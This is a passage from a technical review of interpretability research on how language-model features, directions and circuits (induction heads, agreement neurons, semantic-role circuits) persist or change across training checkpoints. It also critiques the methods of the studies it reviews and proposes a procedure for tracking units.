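Crosscoders and matching both define a feature by what it responds to, so they can show that its direction has changed while its meaning stayed the same. If its meaning changes, they are likely to record that one feature ended and another started. For example, Ge and colleagues found three features that all respond to repeated passages of text, each present during a different stretch of training, with no overlap. Larger dictionaries divided the concept among even more features. A feature that seems to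 disappear in a crosscoder may therefore have changed only slightly in what it responds to.

### Directions keep moving after meanings form

Xu and colleagues applied SAE-Track to three Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion weights and to two reproductions of GPT-2. They distinguished token-level features, which respond to one token such as "century", from concept-level features, which respond to various related tokens, such as those about user authentication.

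To measure when a feature forms, they take the 25 tokens in context that activate it most at the end of training and look up the model's activations for the same tokens at earlier checkpoints. The measure is

M(t) = average similarity among these 25 − average similarity among random tokens.

If the 25 activation vectors have an average similarity of 0.6 and random ones 0.2, M is 0.4. Token-level features typically had high M from the start. This is unsurprising, because an untrained network gives every occurrence of "century" the same embedding, and so similar activations in later layers. Concept-level features started lower, and most rose gradually.

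Some features became more specific during training. At initialization, one feature responded to the word "firm" both as an adjective, as in "a firm threat", and as a noun for a company. By the end of training, the examples that activated it most strongly were nearly all about companies, especially law firms, so a label of "the word 'firm'" given at initialization would have been only partly right.

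The features' directions took longer to settle than their meanings. Their similarity to the final directions was low at first, rose quickly, and then levelled off. Even features whose meanings were already stable kept changing direction noticeably, and the directions stabilized fully only late in training. A person judged whether each feature's meaning was stable by reading the examples that activated it most strongly, and could have missed small changes.

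Because each SAE inherits its features from the one before, the features could look more continuous than they are. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure backwards, starting with an SAE for the final checkpoint, and found the same overall pattern. This is good evidence for the general course of development, but it doesn't show that a particular feature would have the same history in both directions. Xu and colleagues also caution that features from initialization can't be followed strictly through the whole run.

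### A turning point around step 1,000

Ge and colleagues studied features at 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, mainly in the middle layer of each model. They found two common patterns. Some features were present at initialization, weakened abruptly and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, or 0.7% of the way through training, and peaked at very different times. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, however, most features were present from initialization.

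Features that formed during training usually lasted. Most were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints, which is a high share because many of the checkpoints come early in training. Of the 32 checkpoints, 20 come before step 10,000, and 11 of those come before step 1,000. A feature that forms at step 1,000 can therefore be present at no more than 21 checkpoints (66%), and it can miss only one of those and still exceed 60%.

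The features' directions were less stable. Around step 1,000, most features rotated nearly 90 degrees from their earlier directions. They rotated more slowly after that, and their final directions were still noticeably similar to those just after the large rotation.

More complex features tended to peak later, but only loosely. A language model's complexity ratings for 100 features had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of the peak, which accounts for about 10% of the variation. The clearest examples come from Pythia-6.9B, where features that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. That is 7% to 70% of the way through training, too late for these features to be part of a structure that is complete after 1%.

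The unembedding matrix, or readout, reorganizes at about the same time. It turns a model's last hidden state into a score for every possible next token, using one row of weights per token. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a crosscoder on these rows instead of on activations, again with 32 checkpoints per model. In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, the readout changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through the run. In OLMo-2-7B, the largest changes came at 1% to 3%, but they did not stand out clearly from chance.

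The readout's features then developed differently across models. Nearly all persisted in Pythia-6.9B, while most in OLMo-2-7B emerged late. The choice of checkpoints also affected the results. In Pythia-1B, 24% of features peaked early and then decayed, but this fell to 0.02% when He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256. The percentage of features that persist therefore means little unless we know which checkpoints were used.

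The timing also depends on training settings. He and colleagues trained small models, each with 31 million weights, that differed only in the readout's learning rate. The typical readout feature peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, at step 64 with the normal rate, and at step 32 with four times the normal rate. The final losses were nearly the same. In these models, the early peak partly reflects how fast the readout learned.

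### When do features start to affect the output?

A feature can be present without influencing the model's predictions. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured this influence for subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". They trained crosscoders on groups of two or three checkpoints from Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B. For each feature, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change if the feature's activation were set to zero. They then divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total across checkpoints, so effects of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 at three checkpoints would become shares of 10%, 40% and 50%.

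Pythia-1B's accuracy on these tasks rose from near chance after 128 million tokens to over 90% after 4 billion, about 1.3% of the way through training. It then levelled off, but the features behind it kept changing:

| What the feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
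| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

These examples fit a broader pattern in which features for particular word fragments lost influence and more general grammatical features gained it. Still, many of the most influential features mattered at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

BLOOM, a multilingual model, changed in a similar way. Early in training, it often had separate features for the same grammatical role in different languages. Between 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, its accuracy on agreement hardly changed, but languages written in the Latin alphabet came to share more of their most influential features, while Arabic and Hindi shared fewer.

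The shares measure only the size of an effect, so a feature that helps and one that hurts can have the same share. Bayazit and colleagues also estimated the effects from gradients instead of removing every feature, and chose checkpoints where they expected large changes. A fall from 53% to 15% means a feature lost influence, but the feature may still be present and respond to the same text.

Similarly, a feature may be present well before it affects the output. He et al. trained probes to read from Pythia-6.9B's last hidden state whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. At step 512, the probe was almost always right, but the model's own choice of verb was still at chance because the readout couldn't yet use the information. Dating a feature by its effect on the output can therefore place its formation too late, especially in the first 1% or so of training.

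Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, searched for small sets of directions that preserve a model's predictions at each checkpoint. In seven language models, keeping about 7% of the candidate directions by weight was typically enough. But they point out that such results describe the population of directions as a whole. The share needed could stay at 7% even if every direction in the set changed.

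### The case for an early scaffold

Stecher and colleagues claim that a scaffold of lasting features forms early. To support this, they trained SAEs on four layers of Pythia-160M and four of Pythia-410M, at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They call a feature persistent if it is stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. In the smaller model, 51 of the 2,408 features active at the end were persistent, and in the larger one, 49 of 4,114 were.

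By step 1,000, 37 of the 51 features (73%) and 29 of the 49 (59%) were already present. At that point the smaller model's loss was still above 5 nats, compared with 2.9 at the end of training. About a third of the early features were weakly active in the untrained network. Models trained from other random seeds had a similar number of persistent features, to within 12%, so the results don't seem to depend on a single run.

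Stecher and colleagues examine how other features develop around the persistent ones. They link a broad feature to a narrower one in a later layer if the narrower one fires mostly on tokens where the broad one fires too. Following these links from the persistent features reaches 31% of the smaller model's active features at step 1,000 and 64% at the end of training. In the larger model, the share grows from 23% to 53%.

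They conclude that the first 1% of training selects the scaffold and that the rest mainly adjusts directions around it. The links show that many narrow features fire in the same contexts as broad ones, but not that the broad features helped the narrow ones form, so the links don't establish this conclusion on their own.

### Does the selection rule favour early features?

The definition of persistence excludes every feature that forms after step 40,000, when 72% of training remains. A feature that first appears at step 40,000 can be stable in at most four of the six checkpoints, and one that first appears at step 80,000 in at most three.

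Stecher and colleagues tested stricter rules on the smaller model. Requiring stability in five checkpoints raised the share of stable features present by step 1,000 from 73% to 86%, and requiring all six raised it to 100%. They take this as support for their conclusion. But step 1,000 is one of the six checkpoints, so a feature stable in all six must be present by then, and the result would be 100% for any model with at least one such feature.

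The original figures are still somewhat informative, because most of the features that qualified were present at step 1,000, even though features that first appeared at step 10,000 or 40,000 could also qualify. But to show that early features are unusually durable, researchers would have to follow early and later features for the same number of steps. For example, they could compare how many features first seen at steps 1,000, 40,000 and 80,000 survive the next 40,000 steps.

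Stecher and colleagues also tried to predict which features would become persistent, using only information from step 1,000. Their predictor had an AUC of 0.80 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one. An AUC of 0.80 means that the predictor ranks a future persistent feature above a non-persistent one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a predictor still can't pick out the persistent features reliably. Of the smaller model's 3,198 active features at step 1,000, 37 became persistent. The predictor's top 37 choices included 4 of them, and its top 370 included only about 17.

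How broadly a feature fires is one of the best predictors of whether it persists, but breadth may be partly built into the definition of persistence. Stecher and colleagues report that 43% of the broadest quarter of features at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. A quarter of 3,198 is about 800, so 43% would be over 300 features, far more than the 37 persistent ones. The most likely explanation is that persistent features also had to be broad, a condition that appears in an appendix but not in the main definition. That would make it less surprising that broad features were more likely to qualify. Breadth still seems to help a feature last, given the large difference in survival.

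### Removing the persistent features

To test whether these features matter, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them at once and measured the rise in the model's loss. For comparison, they removed similar numbers of broad features that weren't persistent and of narrow features. The table shows the extra loss in nats with 95% intervals:

| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
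| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad but not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

An extra 0.90 nats of loss cuts the typical probability of the correct token by 59%, and an extra 0.52 nats cuts it by 41%. As a group, the persistent features clearly matter to both models.

It is less clear whether persistent features matter because they persist. In the smaller model, the intervals for persistent and other broad features overlap considerably, so the two groups could be equally important, though the overlap doesn't prove it. All the measurements use the same 32 pieces of text, so an interval for the difference between the groups would be more informative than a separate interval for each group.

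The larger model gives better evidence, since removing its persistent features harms performance far more than removing either comparison group. But removing its narrow features does more harm than removing the broad ones that weren't persistent, even though Stecher and colleagues included narrow features as a baseline that should have almost no effect. The 91-fold gap they claim between persistent and narrow features comes from the smaller model, where the effect of removing narrow features is indistinguishable from zero, so the ratio has no clear meaning.

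Most of the increase in the smaller model's loss came from removing 19 of the 51 persistent features. When Stecher and colleagues had a language model label all 51, these 19 received low confidence or looked like artefacts. Many of them respond to replacement characters for unreadable text or to fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. Removing these 19 alone raised the loss by 0.91 nats, though the interval runs from 0.06 to 2.55. Removing the other 32, which respond to recognizable things such as word endings and sentence openings, raised it by 0.001 nats. So the features a researcher would most want to label and follow had no measurable joint effect on the loss.

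### A layer that changed late

The last layer of Pythia-160M had no persistent features. It had 612 active features at step 80,000 but only 39 at step 120,000. The layer's activations had collapsed into far fewer dimensions, while the model's loss kept falling. Training the SAE on ten times as much data did not bring the features back.

At the final checkpoint, replacing this layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction did more damage than replacing them with their average, so the missing features may be partly due to a failure of the SAE. But measures that don't involve an SAE also showed the activations changing sharply more than halfway through training. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that everything after the first 1% of training is refinement. Stecher and colleagues found no such collapse in the last layer they studied in the larger model.

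### Early directions in the finished model

The most direct test of whether the persistent features were finished at step 1,000 is to put their directions from that step into the final model. When Stecher and colleagues did this for all the persistent features, the loss rose by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one, slightly more than when the features were removed altogether. Yet the features' firing patterns at step 1,000 already resembled the final ones.

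Step 1,000 may be an especially bad time to copy directions, because it falls at the turning point that Ge and colleagues found. Directions from step 10,000 might work much better. Part of the change could also be a rotation shared by all the features in a layer. This would preserve their arrangement relative to one another, so a single correction would make all the old directions usable again. He and colleagues corrected for such rotations when they compared readouts, but the experiment with the persistent features included no such correction.

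The finding that firing patterns settle before directions may partly reflect how Stecher and colleagues selected features. They chose features whose firing patterns matched from one checkpoint to the next, which guaranteed some stability in those patterns, but they set no such requirement for directions. Selecting features by direction and then checking their firing patterns would show how much of the difference comes from the selection. The evidence that directions move is stronger, because studies using all three tracking methods found it.

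For someone who wants to reuse a probe, the vectors eᵢ are more relevant than the directions dᵢ, because eᵢ is used to read a feature from the activations, much as a probe is. Using the vectors from step 1,000 in the final model raised the loss by 0.58 nats for the smaller model and 0.44 for the larger one, about 64% and 85% of the increase from removing the features.

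## Do circuits keep the same parts?

A neuron or feature rarely produces a behaviour by itself. To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model has to detect that one name appears twice and then output the other. Attention heads and neurons in several layers contribute to this. Researchers call the parts that cause a behaviour, together with the connections between them, a circuit. The parts are its nodes, and the connections, which carry one part's output to another, are its edges.

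### How researchers find a circuit

The basic method is patching. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". The researcher then copies a part's activation from the second run into the first and checks whether the model's prediction shifts from "is" to "are". Researchers can also replace the activation with its average over many prompts, which removes information specific to the current prompt.

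In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues turn these two tests into percentages. Let G be the model's average preference for the verb that fits the first prompt, measured as a difference in log-probability. Then

necessity = (G₁ − G_averaged) / G₁ and sufficiency = (G₁ − G_copied) / (G₁ − G₂),

where G₁ and G₂ are the values for the two unaltered prompts. In the fully trained Pythia-1B, G₁ is 3.48 and G₂ is −3.48. Averaging the activations of a circuit with 18 neurons and one head lowered G₁ to 0.76, so the circuit's necessity is 2.72/3.48, or 78%. Copying in activations from the second prompt lowered it to −2.29, so its sufficiency is 5.77/6.96, or 83%.

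Patching every part separately is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects first, using a method called attribution. It multiplies the difference in a part's activation between the two prompts by the gradient, which is how much the output changes per unit of activation. If the activation differs by 2 and the gradient is 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. The estimate can be wrong because the relationship between activation and output is usually curved, so careful researchers check the top-ranked parts by patching them.

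Parts chosen by their effect on the output may persist differently from neurons chosen by their response, such as those in the carrier sets that Wilam followed in OpenCoder. Like a feature, a neuron can be active without affecting the output, and a change elsewhere in the network can remove its effect while it still responds to the same words. But selecting by effect leaves out neurons that respond without affecting the output, and these may change the most.

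*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) shows how the two criteria can disagree. Xu studied induction heads, which help a model repeat sequences from earlier in the text, in three models that use about a billion weights per token. Xu first identified the heads by their attention patterns. Two-thirds of the final induction heads already qualified within the first 0.3–2% of training, but the early and final sets had a Jaccard index of only 0.29 to 0.33. The index is lower because it also counts early heads that no longer qualify at the end. For example, if 17 heads qualify early and 9 at the end, with 6 in both sets, the early set contains two-thirds of the final one, but the index is 6/20, or 0.30.

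Xu then removed early heads that no longer qualified as induction heads. Those that had come to attend mainly to the first token of the text no longer mattered for induction. But induction depends on finding earlier copies of the current token, so heads that had come to attend to those copies still mattered and remained part of the circuit.

### The steps stay while the heads change

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. In Pythia-160M, one head started copying the correct name to the output after about 4 billion tokens (1.3% of training) and stopped at about 30 billion (10%). Another head helped the model continue ordered series, such as numbers, until late in training, when a third head took over this role. The model's performance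 stayed about the same.

To test whether the model still solved the two-name task in the same way, Tigges and colleagues worked out the steps in the finished model:

1. Some heads detect the repeated name.
2. Others use this information to direct attention away from it.
3. A last group copies the remaining name to the output or lowers the score of the repeated one.

At each checkpoint they tested, they identified the heads filling these roles. They measured how much each step mattered by dividing the effect of disabling the heads in that role by the effect of disabling all the heads that could affect the same next step. This ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last group. It didn't change dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

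This is good evidence that an algorithm can persist when the heads that carry it out change. However, the test began only once all the types of head were present, and it covered only the steps found in the finished model. It was also limited to a single task, and Tigges and colleagues caution that results may differ for more complex tasks. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) reports a similar result for a circuit that was still forming, where the top-ranked heads changed but the relation between their roles did not.

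Some apparent changes in a circuit come from the cutoff used to define it. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer on a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%. With that cutoff, if the best head carries the answer on 91% of prompts at one checkpoint and 89% at the next, the circuit grows from one head to at least two, although almost nothing has changed. Across ten Pythia-160M runs, the size of the smallest set they found changed in 106 of 161 comparisons between successive checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy.

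The cutoff doesn't explain everything, though. In one run, accuracy on the two-name task stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

### The same neurons, a different route

Yao and colleagues tracked subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B and in ten training runs of Pythia-410M. They used sentences with a second noun before the verb, such as "The guard near the doctors". A model scored a point only if it chose the right verb for both the singular and the plural version of a sentence. No model had reached 2% by step 512. Pythia-1B scored 99.0% at step 2,000, 1.4% of the way through training, and 94.8% at the end.

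At each checkpoint, they ranked the neurons at the subject's position by attribution. They then estimated how many of the top neurons it took to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. They also scored each attention head by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. L15H7 is head 7 in layer 15:

| Step | Neurons in the set | Also in the previous set | Score of L15H7 | Score of L13H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
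| 2,000 | 555 | – | 49.4% | below 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 70 | 51.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 40 | 42.8% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 21 | 24.5% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 20 | 8.5% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 29 | 3.9% | 67.1% |

The model has 131,072 neurons of this kind, so sets this small would share almost no neurons by chance. At least 485 of the 555 neurons in the set at step 2,000 had left by step 5,000, but 18 of the 21 in the set at step 18,000 were still there at the end. The early circuit therefore predicted the final one poorly, even though the model already performed the task almost perfectly.

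The heads kept changing for longer. L15H7 was the most important head at step 2,000, but L13H7 had overtaken it by step 18,000. Yao and colleagues traced the routes between parts and found that neurons that had acted through L15H7 gradually switched to L13H7. In all ten Pythia-410M runs, the set of the three most important heads changed between step 2,000 and the end, though four runs kept the same leading head.

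Two of these runs had sudden rises in loss late in training. Between steps 50,000 and 143,000, one lost all 12 neurons in its set and the other lost 34 of 35. Agreement accuracy didn't fall in the run that lost all 12. So even a small circuit that has been stable for tens of thousands of steps can be replaced.

### When do semantic role circuits settle?

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, studied how models choose a word that fits its role in an event. "The courier delivered the package to the" calls for a destination such as "office", while "with the" calls for an instrument such as "truck". For each role, they used attribution to find the 200 most important edges at each checkpoint and ranked the nodes by the importance of their edges.

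They consider a circuit consolidated when its top 20 nodes have a Jaccard index of at least 0.6 with those at the next checkpoint, twice in a row. Two sets of 20 nodes that share 15 contain 25 distinct nodes, so their index is 15/25, or 0.6. The rule so allows up to five of the 20 nodes to change between neighbouring checkpoints. In principle, all 20 could change over four such intervals and the circuit would still count as consolidated.

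The results for Pythia-1B were:

| Role | Removing the circuit consistently does harm from | Top 20 nodes consolidate at |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | step 32 | step 128 |
| Location | step 128 | step 128 |
| Time | step 512 | step 5,000 |
| Beneficiary | never passed the threshold | step 50,000 |

Three of the four circuits became necessary within the first 0.4% of training and consolidated within the first 3.5%. In Aljaafari and colleagues' figures, a circuit becomes necessary before its structure settles or at the same time, although they conclude that structure settles first.

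The earliest dates are also hard to interpret. At step 32, the smaller Pythia models that Fehlauer and colleagues studied were still learning how common each token is. A circuit that matters at that point is therefore unlikely to be a working mechanism for semantic roles. Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits found while a model still performs a task poorly are generally not meaningful.

The threshold for consolidation is also easier to reach than it looks. The final circuits have only 31 to 36 nodes. If the circuits at two checkpoints had the same 35 nodes but in random order, their top 20s would have an index of about 0.4. A node can also be a layer's whole block of 8,192 neurons, which can stay in the circuit while the neurons inside it exchange roles.

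Aljaafari and colleagues found that the edges kept changing for tens of thousands of steps. Their evidence is indirect, because it comes from overall properties such as the number of edges relative to nodes and the distribution of importance. They also report low edge overlaps of 0.11 to 0.17, but these are between different models, not checkpoints of one run.

### An early circuit that the final one hides

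A circuit found at the end of training may reveal nothing about how the model behaved earlier. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) found that Pythia models go through a period when they usually get the two-name task wrong. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M preferred the correct name in only 31.7% of prompts, compared with 50% for guessing. Its loss on ordinary text was falling at the time.

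At this stage, a group of heads was copying the repeated name to the output. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with their average on prompts without a repeated name, the model's preference moved towards the correct answer. The head that later suppresses the repeated name most was still almost inactive. It gave 0.9% of its attention to the name's second mention at step 2,000, 85% at step 3,000, and 93% at the end of training.

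Copying this head's final weights into the model from step 2,000 raised the correct name's average lead over the repeated one from −0.75 to 0.85, closing 35% of the gap to its final value of 3.79. The same experiment closed 68% of the gap in Pythia-410M and 41% in Pythia-1B. The missing head therefore explains a good part of the early failure, but not all of it. The result suggests that weights from the end of training can still work with some of the early model's activations, even though the directions of learned features keep changing.

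A part's effect can reverse during training, which a researcher would miss by recording only that the part matters. Replacing Pythia-160M's activations at the second mention of the name with random values increased the correct name's lead by 0.92 at step 2,000 but reduced it by 4.13 at the end of training. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes a head that contributed to a task early in training, but by step 32,000 removing it improved performance.

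This is consistent with the stable algorithm that Tigges and colleagues found, because they started testing only after all the types of head had appeared. But it means their result can't be extended back to the first steps of training.

### Algorithms, nodes and edges

Of the levels examined in these studies, the algorithm persists most, at least for the two-name task once the circuit has formed. How much the nodes persist depends partly on how researchers measure overlap. In Pythia-1B, consecutive sets of agreement neurons shared 84–100% of the smaller set's members. But the Jaccard index, which also counts shrinkage and growth as change, was 0.12, 0.47, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.67. By the rule used for semantic roles, these neurons would never have consolidated.

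How stable a circuit looks also depends on how many components are listed. L15H7 fell from first to fourth place among the heads, which is a major change in which heads contribute most but might not change a list of 20 nodes. List length could therefore explain why semantic role circuits seem to settle early while studies of leading heads find continued turnover, although the tasks also differ.

The studies also differ on size. The agreement circuit shrank, and the circuit in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* shrank from 24 parts at step 1,000 to 13 at the end. But in the run that He, Wu and colleagues followed most closely, the smallest set of heads they found grew from one to five, and Tigges and colleagues found no clear pattern. Shrinking is therefore not a general sign that a circuit has matured.

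Evidence about edges is the most limited. The clearest case is the agreement circuit, where many of the same neurons began to affect the output through a different head. After step 18,000, an earlier list of those neurons would still have been mostly correct, but an earlier diagram of their connections to the output would not.

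## How should units be tracked across checkpoints?

An early list of neurons can stay mostly correct while an early diagram of their connections goes out of date. Whether an old finding is still usable therefore depends on what someone wants to do with it. If structure did settle early, researchers could save work in four ways, each of which needs a different kind of persistence:

| Use of an early finding | What has to persist | How to check it |
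|---|---|---|
| Keep a unit's label | its firing pattern | read the inputs that activate it now, weakly as well as strongly |
| Keep a probe or monitor running | the direction it reads and the scale of its scores | score labelled examples at the new checkpoint |
| Predict a unit's later role | a link between early properties and later role | make predictions for a training run that played no part in finding the link |
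| Trace a finding back in time | the unit's identity at every checkpoint on the way | compare each checkpoint directly with the last one |

A unit's early properties can predict what it becomes even if the unit changes during training. These predictions can still be too inaccurate to use. For example, most of the top choices made by the step-1,000 predictor of persistent features were wrong.

Tracing units backwards from the finished model makes them look more stable than following them forwards from an early checkpoint. Suppose 200 neurons respond to a concept early in training, 80 respond at the end, and 60 respond at both points. Someone who starts from the finished model finds that 75% of the neurons that respond to the concept already did so at the early checkpoint, while someone who labelled the early neurons finds that only 30% of the labels still hold.

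### A tracking procedure

1. **Name the object.** "Neuron 212 in layer 5 responds to French" is a testable claim. "The representation of French is stable" could refer to a neuron, a direction or a whole layer.
2. **Fix the inputs.** Use the same texts and token positions at every checkpoint. Prepare two batches of the same kind, so that one can select the units and the other can test them.
3. **Record firing patterns.** Store each unit's activation on every input, not just its strongest examples. For a probe, store the direction as well.
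4. **Compare.** Within a run, compare each neuron with the neuron at the same index. Between runs or separately trained dictionaries, match the units one to one.
5. **Set a chance level and a noise ceiling.** Chance is the agreement between unrelated units. The ceiling is the agreement between two measurements of one checkpoint.
6. **Use fixed distances.** Compare checkpoints that are the same number of steps apart, and compare the first and last checkpoints directly.
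7. **Remove the unit.** At both checkpoints, replace its activation with its average, and compare the damage with that from removing similar units chosen at random.

Researchers usually match units with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total correlation. Suppose old unit A correlates 0.9 with new unit 1 and 0.8 with new unit 2, while old unit B correlates 0.8 with unit 1 and 0.1 with unit 2. Matching the most correlated pair first puts A with 1 and B with 2, for a total of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm puts A with 2 and B with 1, for a total of 1.6.

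Matching is also a useful second check within a run because it reveals neurons that have swapped roles. The chance level for these matches has to come from running the same search on unrelated data or, as in the work on universal neurons, on random mixtures of neurons.

Researchers should test a probe on the checkpoint it was trained on before applying it to a later one. Otherwise, a failure at the later checkpoint might only mean that the probe never worked well. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes probes for whether a statement is true. On held-out data, they reached an AUC of 0.947 for one model and 0.966 for another before the researchers applied them to fine-tuned versions.

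### A worked example

This example is illustrative. It takes its chance level, 0.05, and its noise ceiling, 0.84, from Wilam's study of Python elements. Suppose the carrier sets from two checkpoints overlap by 0.60, an invented figure. Then

share of possible agreement = (0.60 − 0.05) / (0.84 − 0.05) = 0.55 / 0.79 ≈ 0.70.

So 70% of the possible agreement remains, even though the raw turnover is 40%.

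The result also depends on both reference values. Wilam found that the carrier sets of two different Python elements typically share 13% of their neurons. Using this as the chance level lowers the result to 66%. Using the lower ceiling of 0.74, which Wilam found at the first checkpoint after resampling the code structures, raises it to 80%. It is therefore better to report the raw overlap and both reference values than the final percentage alone.

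Now suppose that a set keeps 90% of its members over each of ten intervals. If the losses are independent and permanent, 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the original members remain at the end. But if a fifth of the missing original members return in each interval, the remaining share x changes according to

xₙ₊₁ = 0.9xₙ + 0.2(1 − xₙ),

and 68% are present after ten intervals. Both sets lose 10% of their current members per interval, so only a direct comparison of the first and last checkpoints can distinguish them. This matters in practice, since more than half of the neurons that left a carrier set in Wilam's study later returned.

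Chains of matched features have the opposite weakness. If a feature correlates 0.71 with its match at the next checkpoint, and that match correlates 0.71 with its own successor, the first and last features can still be uncorrelated, just as two 45-degree turns make a right angle. Stecher and colleagues guard against this by also correlating each persistent feature directly with its final version.

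### How spacing and units of measurement mislead

Wilam describes four measurement errors made and corrected during the study. Two of them produced settling dates for carrier sets that had not settled.

The original rule counted a set as settled once it kept at least 70% of its neurons at a later partner checkpoint and stayed above that level. In one version, the partner had seen 1.25 to 2 times as many tokens. Near the end of training, only the closest partners were available, and closer checkpoints are more alike. One element kept 61% of its neurons with a partner at 1.56 times as many tokens, but 72% with a partner at 1.25 times. This made twelve elements seem to settle at the same late checkpoint.

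The other false dates came from a short extra run with a falling learning rate. Its checkpoints were so close together that all 169 elements were above the threshold from the start. The corrected rule requires a set to be below the threshold before crossing it, and then to stay above it for at least two more checkpoints. Two ways of choosing partners must also agree, and no element meets all these requirements.

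Uneven spacing between checkpoints can also make change seem to speed up when it is slowing down. The share of neurons kept between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 66% early in the run to 49% late, but the gap between those checkpoints had grown from 1,000 steps to tens of thousands. At a fixed distance of 50,000 to 100,000 steps, turnover beyond noise fell from 53% to 35%.

Dividing turnover by the number of steps between checkpoints doesn't solve this, because the two aren't proportional. Even a checkpoint compared with itself shows 16% turnover when the prompts differ. An earlier draft of Wilam's study divided turnover this way and concluded that the rate of change was roughly constant.

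The remaining error came from the scale used to measure responses. When Wilam divided each neuron's response by its usual spread, responses grew for 144 of the 169 elements, but the raw responses shrank for 148. For example, if a response falls from 2 to 1.5 while the usual spread falls from 1 to 0.5, the standardized response rises from 2 to 3. Both versions are worth checking before concluding that a unit has become more responsive.

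### When the dictionary changes and the model doesn't

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can make a model's features appear to change even when the model is exactly the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations of Llama-3-8B from different random starting points, and only 30% of the features were shared between runs (cited in Delisle and Tan, 2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*).

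Comparing separately trained SAEs from two checkpoints therefore requires at least two SAEs per checkpoint. If two SAEs for the same checkpoint share 50% of their features and SAEs for different checkpoints share 40%, most of the mismatch between checkpoints comes from training the SAEs.

One-to-one matching can also miss structure that two SAEs share. One SAE may use a single feature for French text where another uses several for different kinds of French. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measured how well features from one SAE could reproduce a map of influences between features in another. The score was 0.246 when each feature was matched to a single counterpart and 0.568 when it could be matched to a combination of up to 32 features. A failed match is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the information.

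The problem can be worst for the features that seem most important. In the middle layers of many language models, a few huge activations put 70–99.9% of the variance along one direction. Delisle and Tan show that common SAEs rebuild this direction from a different group of features each time.

For example, the activation (10, 0) can be written exactly as 10 × (1, 0), which uses one feature, or as 6.25 × (0.8, 0.6) + 6.25 × (0.8, −0.6), which uses two. Removing the second of these two features leaves (5, 3.75), with an unwanted 3.75 in a direction that was previously zero. This damage makes the feature look important, even though another SAE may not contain it.

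In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no close counterpart in another SAE, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before training SAEs and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Penalizing large activations also helped, because the two-feature version above needs a total activation of 12.5 instead of 10.

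This may affect the evidence for an early scaffold. Stecher and colleagues used a similar type of SAE on Pythia-160M, one of the affected models. Some broad features may have counted as non-persistent because the next SAE rebuilt the dominant direction differently, which could explain part of the damage from removing them. But the two studies matched features differently, one by firing pattern and the other by direction, so this explanation needs a direct test.

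### Crosscoders can err in both directions

A crosscoder needs no matching, but its sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one checkpoint. Suppose a feature has activation f and true length s at one checkpoint, and the crosscoder gives it length d. With a penalty of strength λ on activation times length, training minimizes

f²(s − d)² + λfd,

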